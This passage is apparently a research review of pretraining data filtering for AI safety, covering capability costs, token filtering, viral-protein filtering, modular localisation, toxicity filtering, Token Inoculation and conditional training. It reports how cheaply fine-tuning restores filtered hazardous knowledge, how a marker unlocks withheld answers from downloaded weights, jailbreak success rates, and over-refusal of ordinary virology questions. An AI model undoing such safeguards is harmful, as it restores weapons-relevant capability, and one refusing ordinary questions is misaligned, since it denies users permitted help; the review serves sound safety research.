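Chen, Tucker and colleagues found no significant drop at this threshold on MMLU, on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, or in mathematics, code or prose. The mathematics results were noisy, with filtering helping at some thresholds and hurting at others. Stricter filtering mainly harmed performance in chemistry and biology. In the text, the researchers give a margin of error only for the WMDP scores.

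The measure for code and prose also makes losses look small. It is based on perplexity, the exponential of the loss:

score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering)

A score of 1 means no change. A score of 0.99 means that perplexity is 1% higher, which raises the loss by about 0.01. If the loss was 3, it would rise by 0.33%, and with the scaling exponent of 0.05, making up for that would take 1.0033^20 ≈ 1.07 times as much compute. Only a score very close to 1 would rule out an increase of this size, though this example doesn't show that the filtered models had such an increase.

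### Why "no observed degradation" doesn't mean no cost

O'Brien and colleagues observed no degradation in unrelated capabilities, but they tested only a narrow range of them. Three of their four general benchmarks test common sense or reading comprehension, which should depend very little on biomedical papers. None of the four tests coding, long mathematical reasoning or instruction-following, and the models had no assistant training.

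MMLU is the most relevant of the four, and its results are less reassuring. The strong filter lowered the score by 1.7 points, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge is a slight regression. The weak filter lowered it by 0.1 points in the main results, 1.0 in the second set, and 2.0 after both models were fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. MMLU has so many questions that sampling noise alone would rarely produce a difference above about 0.8 points between two models answering the same questions.

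Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because the results include only one model for each combination of filters. Madaan and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.57 points on MMLU. With that much variation, two identically trained models could differ by 1.6 points, although the variation could be larger or smaller at 45% accuracy. The data are therefore compatible with a real loss of one or two points, or with no loss.

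The choice of biology questions leaves another gap in the evidence. O'Brien and colleagues treated 53 MMLU subjects as unrelated to biology and used high-school and college biology to measure harmless biological knowledge. They left virology and medical genetics out of both groups because those subjects overlap with WMDP. RMU badly damaged knowledge of virology, so leaving it out could hide one of the largest side effects. O'Brien and colleagues show the score for ordinary biology only as a bar in a chart, and describe the overall effect on general capability as minor.

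The four biology-related subjects probably don't account for the whole MMLU loss from the strong filter. If each of the 57 subjects counted equally, those four would have to fall by an average of 24 points to lower the overall score by 1.7 points. A subject that started at the model's average of 45% could fall only 20 points before reaching the 25% expected from guessing.

The models' weakness also limited what a test could detect. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only until the unfiltered version passed 50% on WMDP biology. It scored 52.8%, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored only 33.7% on WMDP. Removing specialist papers has little effect on a model that would have learned little from them, but a stronger model might have learned much more.

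Specialists are the most likely to notice a loss. A model that has never read the discarded papers on hepatitis B could still answer introductory biology questions but be less useful to someone studying the disease. Neither experiment tested work at that level. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may affect models in ways that standard benchmarks miss, although they expect better classifiers to reduce the problem. They also think filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much, because removing about a tenth of the data did so little harm. That conclusion is reasonable for the tasks they measured, but those results are weak evidence about how filtering affects expert biology.

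### What developers disclose

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, but lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality as obstacles to filtering the large corpora that developers use.

OpenAI gives the most specific description of its filtering in the documents considered here. In the model card for gpt-oss, its open-weight models from August 2025, OpenAI says it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing CBRN filters from GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), an OpenAI paper on the same models, adds that the company roughly halved several biology-related datasets. This probably removed a lot of ordinary biology, but the paper's description of the training data includes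 no estimate of the effect. The GPT-5 system card is more general, describing filters for data quality and personal information, and safety classifiers for harmful or sensitive material, such as sexual content involving minors.

Anthropic discloses less about its released models than about its experiment. The description of training data in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" but doesn't specify what the classifiers look for. Anthropic (2026) uses almost the same wording for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on its Transparency Hub.

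In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues complained that no leading developer had explained what it filtered, how much it removed or how it measured the result. These later descriptions don't give those details either, so the public dispute over filtering at frontier scale still lacks evidence.

Anthropic still treats Claude Opus 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, whatever filtering it did. The protections it lists for this reason include real-time classifiers, access controls and security against theft of the model's weights, but not data filtering. These protections can also hinder researchers. Anthropic says the broader safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 limit access to biology research capabilities that have beneficial uses.

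## Can more precise filtering or larger models reduce the cost to nearby science?

More precise filtering can limit the damage to nearby science, at least in the fairly small models researchers have tested. Removing individual tokens harms neighbouring subjects less than removing whole documents. As models grow, filtered models also fall further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subject, while their performance on general text stays close to normal. However, filtering that spares other subjects isn't necessarily hard to undo.

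### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford measured how much harmless text a document filter discards. Their document classifier flagged 18% of a collection of educational web pages as medical, but only half of the tokens in the flagged pages were about medicine. Of all the pages in the collection, 77% contained at least some medical tokens, so removing the flagged pages still leaves many medical passages in the data.

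They used medicine as the forget domain and biology as the nearby retain domain, because their models were too small to have dangerous skills worth measuring. Medicine included symptoms, treatments, human physiology, immunology and virology, but not epidemiology or non-medical genetics and biochemistry. This boundary is coarser than a biosecurity filter needs, since it puts all of virology in the forget domain.

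A small classifier labels each token using the text before and after it, because a word like "virus" could belong to medicine or to computing. The developer can then either mask the medical tokens or remove them. Loss masking leaves a token in the text but excludes it from the training loss, so the model still uses "malaria" to predict the words that follow but isn't trained to predict "malaria" itself. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the word. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something about medicine from the tokens left in it.

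Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training 521-million-parameter models on data from which the filters had removed 3% to 50% of all tokens. At any given loss on medical text, the token-filtered models had a lower loss on biology than the document-filtered ones, so token filtering gave the better trade-off.

Token removal's advantage over document filtering grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal left the model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was 1/30. Rathi and Radford increased training data in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the parameter count. By that rule, the token-filtered model matched an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters on medical text, and the document-filtered model matched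 one of about 330 million. The smallest model in their main series had 61 million parameters, so the 1/7,000 figure seems to depend on extending the unfiltered curve below its smallest point. The gap between the methods is large enough that a sizeable error in that estimate would not eliminate it.

The cost to biology is known less precisely. Rathi and Radford graph the losses on biology and general text but give no figures for either. On multiple-choice exams, their 1.8-billion-parameter token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical tests, slightly below the unfiltered model on biology, and about the same as it on other subjects. The document-filtered model did as well as the token-filtered models on the retained subjects but retained more medical knowledge. In free conversation, filtering caused a very slight decline on general instructions, though this result comes from a single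 training run. These results suggest that the cost is small, but a model of that size has little knowledge of advanced biology to lose.

Precision also depends on the classifier. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold, which removes nearly all the medical text but also more harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the retained subjects from the remaining text. However, the more aggressive filters made the models worse at everything, so a less accurate classifier leads to a greater loss of capability elsewhere.

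### Removing viruses from protein models

The October 2026 study *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* tested filtering on a subject with a much clearer boundary. A protein language model learns to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, and biologists use it to predict the effects of mutations. The concern is that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, note that developers rely on data filtering to prevent misuse of biological models that anyone can download.

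Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of database entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%.

Removing all viral proteins from the training data made every model worse at predicting viral sequences, but changed the loss on non-viral ones by at most 0.008. The researchers also compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. The table shows how much the rank correlation between the two improved as the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

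| Training data | Gain on viral proteins | Gain on non-viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Filtered | 0.071 | 0.231 |

The filtered models got almost all of the benefit of scale on non-viral proteins and about a third of it on viral ones. On a third task, predicting which distant parts of a protein touch, filtering lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's precision by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and raised it by 0.6 points on non-viral ones.

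At 650 million parameters, a broader filter that removed 42 times as many entries increased the damage to viral prediction by a factor of 1.6, but non-viral performance still hardly changed. The strict Wikipedia filter that Shilov and colleagues tested reduced performance on nearby subjects much more. Training on viral proteins apparently does little to help a model predict other proteins.

The effect of filtering varied a lot between viruses, though. Among the families with enough test sequences, retroviruses, which include HIV, accounted for about 78% of the extra loss in the 3-billion-parameter model. On mutations in the influenza family, filtering lowered the correlation by only 0.018. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so their performance had the most room to fall there. A developer who looked only at the average could conclude that the filter had protected against viruses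 on which it barely changed the model's performance.

### Why a selective filter can be easy to undo

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral sequences. Even for the model with 3 billion parameters, restoring the lost performance took at most 24 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, or 12 to 20 hours on one H100 GPU, at an estimated cost of 47 to 79 dollars. Pretraining that model took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, so the fine-tuning used less than half a percent as many.

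Filtering the protein models' training data was selective but not durable. A filter is selective if the rest of the model's knowledge doesn't rely on the removed data, and durable if restoring the missing knowledge takes a lot of computing or data that is hard to find. Filtering left the models' general understanding of proteins intact, so fine-tuning only had to add what was specific to viruses. The clean separation that limited the harm to other capabilities may also have made the filter easy to reverse. Most of the missing sequences are also in public databases, so the data needed to reverse it is easy to find.

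Text about biological weapons is harder to find. The protein researchers estimate that the computing for one run of the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, so the protection in this case depends mainly on how scarce good data is.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also recovered some of the lost ability. Training the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised its average correlation on viral ones from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the original gap, although the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed well ahead. Legitimate users who need the missing knowledge can restore it just as easily as attackers can, but doing so slightly worsens the model's predictions for other proteins. At 650 million parameters, recovering the viral knowledge raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026, more than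 the filter itself had raised it.

Larger models take more computation to repair. In one comparison, recovery took 4.1 to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations at 650 million parameters and 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ at 3 billion. The larger model learned faster from each step, but it started further behind its unfiltered counterpart. If computation kept growing roughly in proportion to size, as it did between these two models, restoring a model 100 times larger would cost several thousand dollars, which would deter some people but not a well-funded group.

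Rathi and Radford found that larger text models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover, whereas in the protein models the share of pretraining tokens rose with size. Part of the disagreement may come from the totals these shares are measured against, since Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more pretraining data, while every protein model had the same amount. Their results also show that precision and durability can improve together. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

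### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

Filtering has two drawbacks that better classifiers only partly solve. The model learns from any hazardous text the filter misses, and a developer who wants to offer the full capability to trusted users has to train a second model. Knowledge localisation is meant to avoid both problems. The developer trains the model on all the data but steers the hazardous knowledge into a part of the network that can be deleted later.

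Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the general method. In ordinary training, every example can update every parameter. In gradient routing, the developer multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example's label:

update = learning rate × mask × gradient

A mask of 0 stops an example from changing that parameter, and a mask of 1 lets the example have its normal effect. The formula is a simplification, because the original method applies the masks to the gradients of activations. To test removal, the researchers trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to write about forests and trees. They added extra neurons to some layers, steered learning from selected words in the forest stories towards those neurons, and deleted the extra neurons after training. Very brief fine-tuning on other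 stories repaired the damage from the deletion. When only some of the forest stories were labeled, this method removed the ability better than filtering did.

The method can work with incomplete labels because of what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once labelled examples have made part of a network specialise in a subject, unlabelled examples on that subject tend to update the same part. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in the internal representation. After training, that number was also associated with "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

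The original version is expensive. When Shilov and colleagues applied it to their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model, the result at the end of training was about as good as a weakly filtered model at 20% of training. Their own version reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology, and treats the training text in three ways:

1. On text labelled as biology, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved parameters change.
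2. On a sample of text labelled as something else, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
3. On all remaining text, training proceeds as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The table shows how this method and two document filters change effective compute relative to an unfiltered model.

| Method | Biology (to be removed) | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
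|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter (biology only) | −95% | −7% | +10% |
| Strict filter (nearby subjects too) | −96% | −67% | +15% |
| Localisation | −99% | −38% | −5% |

Localisation reduced the model's knowledge of nearby science much less than the strict filter did, but much more than the weak one. Shilov and colleagues argue that it still gives the best trade-off, because for any given loss on the nearby subjects it leaves the model knowing less biology. Their training curves show this, and the step from a 95% to a 99% reduction in effective compute is larger than it looks, since the remainder falls from a twentieth to a hundredth. But a developer who had accurate labels and mainly wanted to protect medicine and chemistry would do better with the weak filter.

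The case for localisation is stronger when labels are unreliable. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its Spanish, with a fifth of the Spanish text left unlabelled. The remaining network learned only as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, less than 1% as many. With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million. Localisation was also about as durable as filtering. Restoring the Wikipedia model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 85 million after weak filtering and 13 million after RMU.

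With the settings in the table, the full version kept for trusted users was poor at biology even before the deletion, as if it had been trained with 85% less compute. Looser settings reduced that penalty to 30% and hardly affected other subjects, but they also left more biology in the model after the deletion, when the penalty was 88% instead of 99%.

### Separate modules for separate subjects

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They added a small module for each restricted subject to every layer of the network. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core network and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the result, but the core learns only some of the time. The developer can later switch each module on or off, so one training run can serve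 users with different permissions. Filtering would need a separate training run for each set of permissions.

In tests on children's stories, Roland and colleagues found that letting the core learn from restricted text more often made it better overall, but also left more of the restricted material behind after the modules were removed. They measured both effects with a compute ratio, the fraction of ordinary training an unmodified model needs to reach the same loss. When the core never learned from the restricted stories, the ratio was 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on the removed topics. When it always learned from them, the ratios rose to 0.97 and 0.89.

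They then trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The modular model came close to separately filtered models on both the removed subjects and general text. They also ran a test at 400 million parameters with half of the labels hidden. Modules removed the subjects much more thoroughly than filtering did, with a compute ratio of 0.60 on those subjects compared with 0.85 for filtering. On general text, the ratio was slightly lower with modules, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

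These ratios aren't comparable with Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown, because Roland and colleagues compare each model with earlier stages of a single training run at the same size, whereas Rathi and Radford compare theirs with smaller models. The modular experiments also leave out the hardest part of the problem, the effect on closely related science. They test general text made up of web pages, code and a broad sample of scientific papers, but don't separately score, say, ordinary cell biology after the virology module is off. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that no method may be able to cleanly separate a restricted capability from a desired one when the two overlap heavily.

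### What changes with scale

Token filtering, protein filtering and modular training all had a larger effect on the removed subject in larger models. Roland and colleagues, whose models ranged from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, suggest this is because a small model improves on virology papers mostly by learning how English works, which it can learn from any text. A larger model has already learned these general patterns, so more of its further improvement comes from facts about viruses, which filtering removes. In the protein results, which fit this explanation, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster.

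This makes filtering more selective as models grow, in that the loss on the removed subject increases while the loss on general text stays small. But it doesn't necessarily mean that filtering does less harm to nearby science. A larger model can learn more biology from the remaining text, which should help. But if specialist facts make up more of what large models learn, the specialist papers that a filter wrongly discards may also matter more. Only Rathi and Radford's graphs for biology show the effect on a neighbouring subject across a wide range of model sizes, and they stop at 1.8 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues measured the harm to nearby science at one size.

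The trends also rest on few training runs for the largest models. The protein study used one run per model, and Roland and colleagues used one at each of their two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, they also changed how they combined gradients, which made the retained virology score too high. They marked their guess at the correct value on the graph.

It seems reasonable to expect the same trend in a model several times larger, but the leading models are much larger than that. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that slip through a filter, or from search results. Localisation might handle missed passages better. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, the share of unlabelled Spanish that leaked into the rest of the network fell as models grew, but only from 8 million parameters to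 64 million. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction training or RLHF would preserve the separation between modules, and any model released as an assistant would go through one or both.

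## Does removing harmful text make a model harder to align?

Removing toxic text from pretraining can make a model harder to align, because the model gets worse at recognising toxicity but can still produce it. Removing knowledge of a subject doesn't seem to cause the same problem when the model only has to refuse every question about it, but it may when the model has to separate dangerous questions from harmless ones. General benchmarks don't detect this problem because they don't test recognition or refusal.

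### Early attempts to remove toxic language

Researchers first met the problem when they tried to stop models from producing insults, threats and slurs. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, a web corpus, after removing documents that a toxicity classifier scored above a threshold. Their strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. When they sampled 25 continuations of each harmless prompt, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 44% to 17%.

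The filter also made the model worse at predicting text. Loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones. Overall, the filtered model's loss roughly matched that of an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters. A toxicity detector built on the model's internal representations also became slightly less accurate. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

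Filtering worsened the model's predictions most on text about and by minorities. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, but filtering raised the loss more on the sentences about women. It also worsened predictions more on text about Hispanic Americans than on text about European Americans, and more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English.

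*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern with methods applied after pretraining to GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model. One method, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model's internal state, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

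Xu and colleagues trace this to the labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments name the minorities they attack, so a classifier learns to associate the dialect and mentions of those minorities with abuse. Better classifiers could reduce this part of the damage. It comes from mistakenly removing or suppressing harmless text, so it isn't evidence that a model needs to train on real abuse.

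### Recognising toxicity and producing it

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence on that question in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 filtered at different toxicity thresholds. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents. The table gives percentage changes relative to a model trained on the full corpus.

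| Filter | Text kept | Identifying toxicity | Producing toxic text | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (least toxic removed) | 92% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |

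Stricter filters made the models less toxic but worse at identifying toxicity. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the identification tasks before testing it, so training directly on the skill did not remove the weakness. They warn that the losses in question answering may come from having less text. But the inverse filter removed more text than the 0.9 threshold and still improved both toxicity identification and question answering. Toxic documents in C4 are also 2.5 times as long as average and score higher for writing quality, so a toxicity filter removes some well-written text.

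Still, moderate filtering offers a fairly good trade-off. At a threshold of 0.5, toxic output fell by more than a third and identification by less than 2%. A developer who planned to use the pretrained model without further training might accept that loss.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Most developers post-train their models, so they care about how toxic a model is after that training. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that including more toxic text in pretraining could make the finished model less toxic.

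Their argument starts from the fact that a network usually has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. If E_i is 0.8, pushing the activations one unit along concept i also moves them 0.8 units along some other concept (or against it), so suppressing the first disturbs the second. In a toy transformer with four dimensions and 12 artificial features, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones. The gap closed as the researchers added examples. They reasoned that a model trained on clean text might likewise have a poorly separated representation of toxicity.

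To test this in a language model, they trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter Olmo-1B on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The toxic share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so the total rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice.

Toxicity was somewhat easier to detect inside models trained on more toxic text. The researchers trained a probe on each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) to distinguish toxic sentences from harmless ones. The probes' average accuracy was about 0.9 points higher in the 25% model than in the clean one (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The difference is small, but the 25% model also had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate, and steering uses those heads.

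Steering here means shifting the activations of the 30 most accurate heads away from toxicity while the model writes. The table compares the clean model with the 10% model, which gave the best results. Toxicity is scored automatically from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and loss is measured on ordinary web text.

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
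|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Before steering, the 10% model was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic on ToxiGen than the clean model with strong steering, and its loss was much lower. The advantage was smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, where the 10% model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering had nearly the same toxicity and loss.

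The losses don't fit the entanglement argument very well. If toxicity were better separated from other concepts, suppressing it should do less damage to the model's other abilities. But medium and strong steering raised the loss by 0.23 and 0.61 in the 10% model, compared with 0.12 and 0.28 in the clean one. Part of any rise is intended, since a detoxified model should be worse at predicting toxic web text. Even so, a loss of 3.23 suggests much less coherent writing, and incoherence might itself lower a toxicity score.

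The results for ordinary post-training matter more to most developers. After preference training with DPO, the 10% model scored 27.5 on ToxiGen and 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 38.9 and 29.7 for the clean model. The difference in loss was only 0.02. After supervised fine-tuning, the benefit nearly disappeared, with ToxiGen scores of 37.6 and 39.3. An automated jailbreak attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful prompts against the strongly steered 10% model and 46% against the strongly steered clean one, but this gap could be due to chance.

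Li and colleagues found that adding toxic text to the training data had no clear effect on general capability. MMLU accuracy was 31.2% for the clean model and between 31.4% and 32.8% for the models trained with toxic text, and the average score on eight other tests stayed between 51% and 52%. The MMLU scores were so close to chance that a real change in either direction might not show. Once toxic text exceeded 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again, though it stayed below that of the clean model. The best share of toxic text for a larger model could be quite different.

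### Refusing a subject the model never learned

If models generally need to see bad material to reject it, filtering out medical text should make a model worse at refusing medical questions. Rathi and Radford tested this with their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models. They trained each model to give a one-sentence refusal to common health questions and a normal answer to general instructions, then tested it on unseen examples of both. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

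The outcome depended on the filtering method. After token removal, the model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing general instructions noticeably more often. After loss masking, which leaves the medical words in the text, it refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned poorly to tell health questions from general instructions, and refused both at almost the same rate.

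Rathi and Radford suggest that token filtering makes learning to refuse medical questions easy because the model only has to separate words it has seen in training from words it hasn't. Their probes support this. Filtered models were only marginally worse than unfiltered ones at telling medical from non-medical tokens, and the gap shrank as models grew. But the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A model that refuses whatever looks unfamiliar can't help with one branch of medicine while refusing another. The general instructions in the test contained no medical questions, and the experiment didn't check whether the model also refused harmless questions about related areas of biology.

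### A manner of speaking and a body of knowledge

The two sets of results are compatible because toxicity, unlike medicine, is a way of speaking. "They should go back where they came from" contains no unusual words, and it could be an insult or a remark about lost parcels. A model trained on clean text still learns those words and can combine them abusively. Even after the strictest filtering by Welbl and colleagues, 41% of toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. Such a model lacks practice in telling the abusive uses from the others.

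Medicine depends on specific facts that a model can't easily reconstruct if it has never read them. If such a model fails to refuse a medical request, its answer will probably be useless, so the failure matters less than it does with toxicity, where producing the text is itself the harm.

O'Brien and colleagues propose much the same distinction, as speculation. They think exposure to bad examples helps with propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, while filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the corpus. They offer this distinction to reconcile their own success in filtering biology with the results for toxic text and with SafeLM, whose developers found that training on safe text alone sometimes made a model easier to jailbreak after safety fine-tuning. In a related result, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding artificial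 documents about well-behaved AI improved alignment more than only removing discussion of misaligned AI.

### Marking hazardous sentences instead of deleting them

Hazardous biology doesn't fit neatly on either side of this distinction. It is a body of knowledge, but a useful assistant has to refuse some virology questions and answer others that use the same vocabulary. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that a model does this better if it knows the answers it must withhold. Their method, Token Inoculation, starts with a finished chat model:

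1. Score each sentence in a set of biology papers by whether its wording is closer to laboratory manipulation or to clinical medicine. Put a special marker before the sentences nearest to manipulation, about 40% of the total, and continue pretraining on the papers.
2. Fine-tune the model on 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker followed by the correct answer, and on 500 of the same questions with no marker and a refusal. Mix in about 7,000 ordinary examples.
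3. Deploy the model without the marker, so that it refuses by default.

The table compares this with RMU and with refusal training on the same data without the hazardous answers. Each cell gives accuracy on hazardous biology questions, then average accuracy on MMLU's biology, virology and non-science subjects. Refusals count as wrong answers, so scores can fall below chance.

| Model | Original | Refusal training | RMU | Token Inoculation |
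|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.6 / 63.9 | 5.0 / 42.2 | 28.0 / 56.0 | 17.4 / 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8 / 75.8 | 1.8 / 42.1 | 33.5 / 69.0 | 26.4 / 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 / 71.9 | 5.8 / 42.4 | 37.0 / 51.6 | 30.2 / 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.2 / 79.7 | 1.9 / 47.9 | 22.9 / 72.7 | 17.9 / 74.2 |
| Phi-4-14B | 75.8 / 73.2 | 7.5 / 59.5 | 29.7 / 52.0 | 22.1 / 74.1 |

Token Inoculation gave a good balance on the two 14-billion-parameter models, but it lowered MMLU accuracy by about 14 points on the smallest model and 16 on Llama. After Token Inoculation, Qwen2.5-14B refused 33 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 97 after refusal training. The original model refused none, so this is still substantial over-refusal.

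To test whether knowledge makes refusals more precise, Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers among the 2,000 hazardous examples from 30% to 100%. They measured

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

When the models had to write their own answers, those trained with Token Inoculation refused 30.1% of virology questions and 87.9% of hazardous ones, for a selectivity of 0.66, compared with 0.49 for refusal training. Across 24 training runs, models that retained more accuracy on hazardous questions when given the marker tended to be more selective (rank correlation 0.54).

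This moderately supports the idea that knowing more about a subject helps a model refuse more precisely. But every model in the experiment had already learned biology in pretraining. The researchers varied how much each model knew by fine-tuning it on wrong answers, which could have disrupted its refusals in other ways. The comparison with refusal training is also limited, because the ordinary examples in that training included no virology. Adding harmless virology questions might have reduced over-refusal without teaching the model any hazardous answers. A more direct test would filter different amounts of hazardous biology from the pretraining data and then train each model to make the same fine distinctions.

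Keeping the knowledge also means losing the durability of filtering. When the researchers supplied the marker, Qwen2.5-14B answered 80.4% of the hazardous questions correctly. Typing the marker into a question didn't help users, because it works only at the start of the model's reply, which the company's software controls. But anyone who had downloaded the weights could put the marker there.

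## What does putting safety signals into pretraining cost?

Small models pretrained with safety signals have shown little measurable loss of capability in comparisons with models given the same amount of ordinary training. In the best-documented experiment, four versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model had average benchmark scores within a point of each other. However, adding documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average by 2 to 5 points. Methods that rewrite large amounts of text also need a lot of extra computing, which benchmark scores don't reflect.

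These methods aim to change a model's disposition, not to remove knowledge.

### Conditional training

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, wanted a model to learn from undesirable text without imitating it. Their most successful method, conditional training, has three steps:

1. Score each sentence or line of code in the corpus with an automatic classifier.
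2. Put a marker meaning "good" before everything that scores above a threshold and a marker meaning "bad" before the rest, then pretrain as usual.
3. When the model is in use, start its output with the "good" marker.

The model still learns to predict the bad sentences, so it learns the grammar and facts they contain. But it also learns that they follow the "bad" marker, which makes it less likely to write similar sentences after the "good" marker.

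Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. The three separate goals were to avoid toxic language, not reveal personal information, and follow a style guide for Python code. Conditional training lowered the average toxicity of the models' output from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Conditionally trained models were slightly more accurate than ordinary ones on LAMBADA, a language test, and did about as well on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, after fine-tuning on each task. But on HumanEval, the conditionally trained model solved fewer coding problems than the ordinary one. Filtering out code that broke the style guide did not reduce the number of problems solved when the researchers gave each model 100 attempts at every problem.

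The researchers also compared each model's output probabilities with those of a much larger OpenAI model, on text the larger model wrote. By this measure, filtering did the most damage for two of the three goals, while conditional training always offered one of the best trade-offs. The measure favours models trained the same way as the larger one, so part of the apparent damage may be a harmless difference in style.

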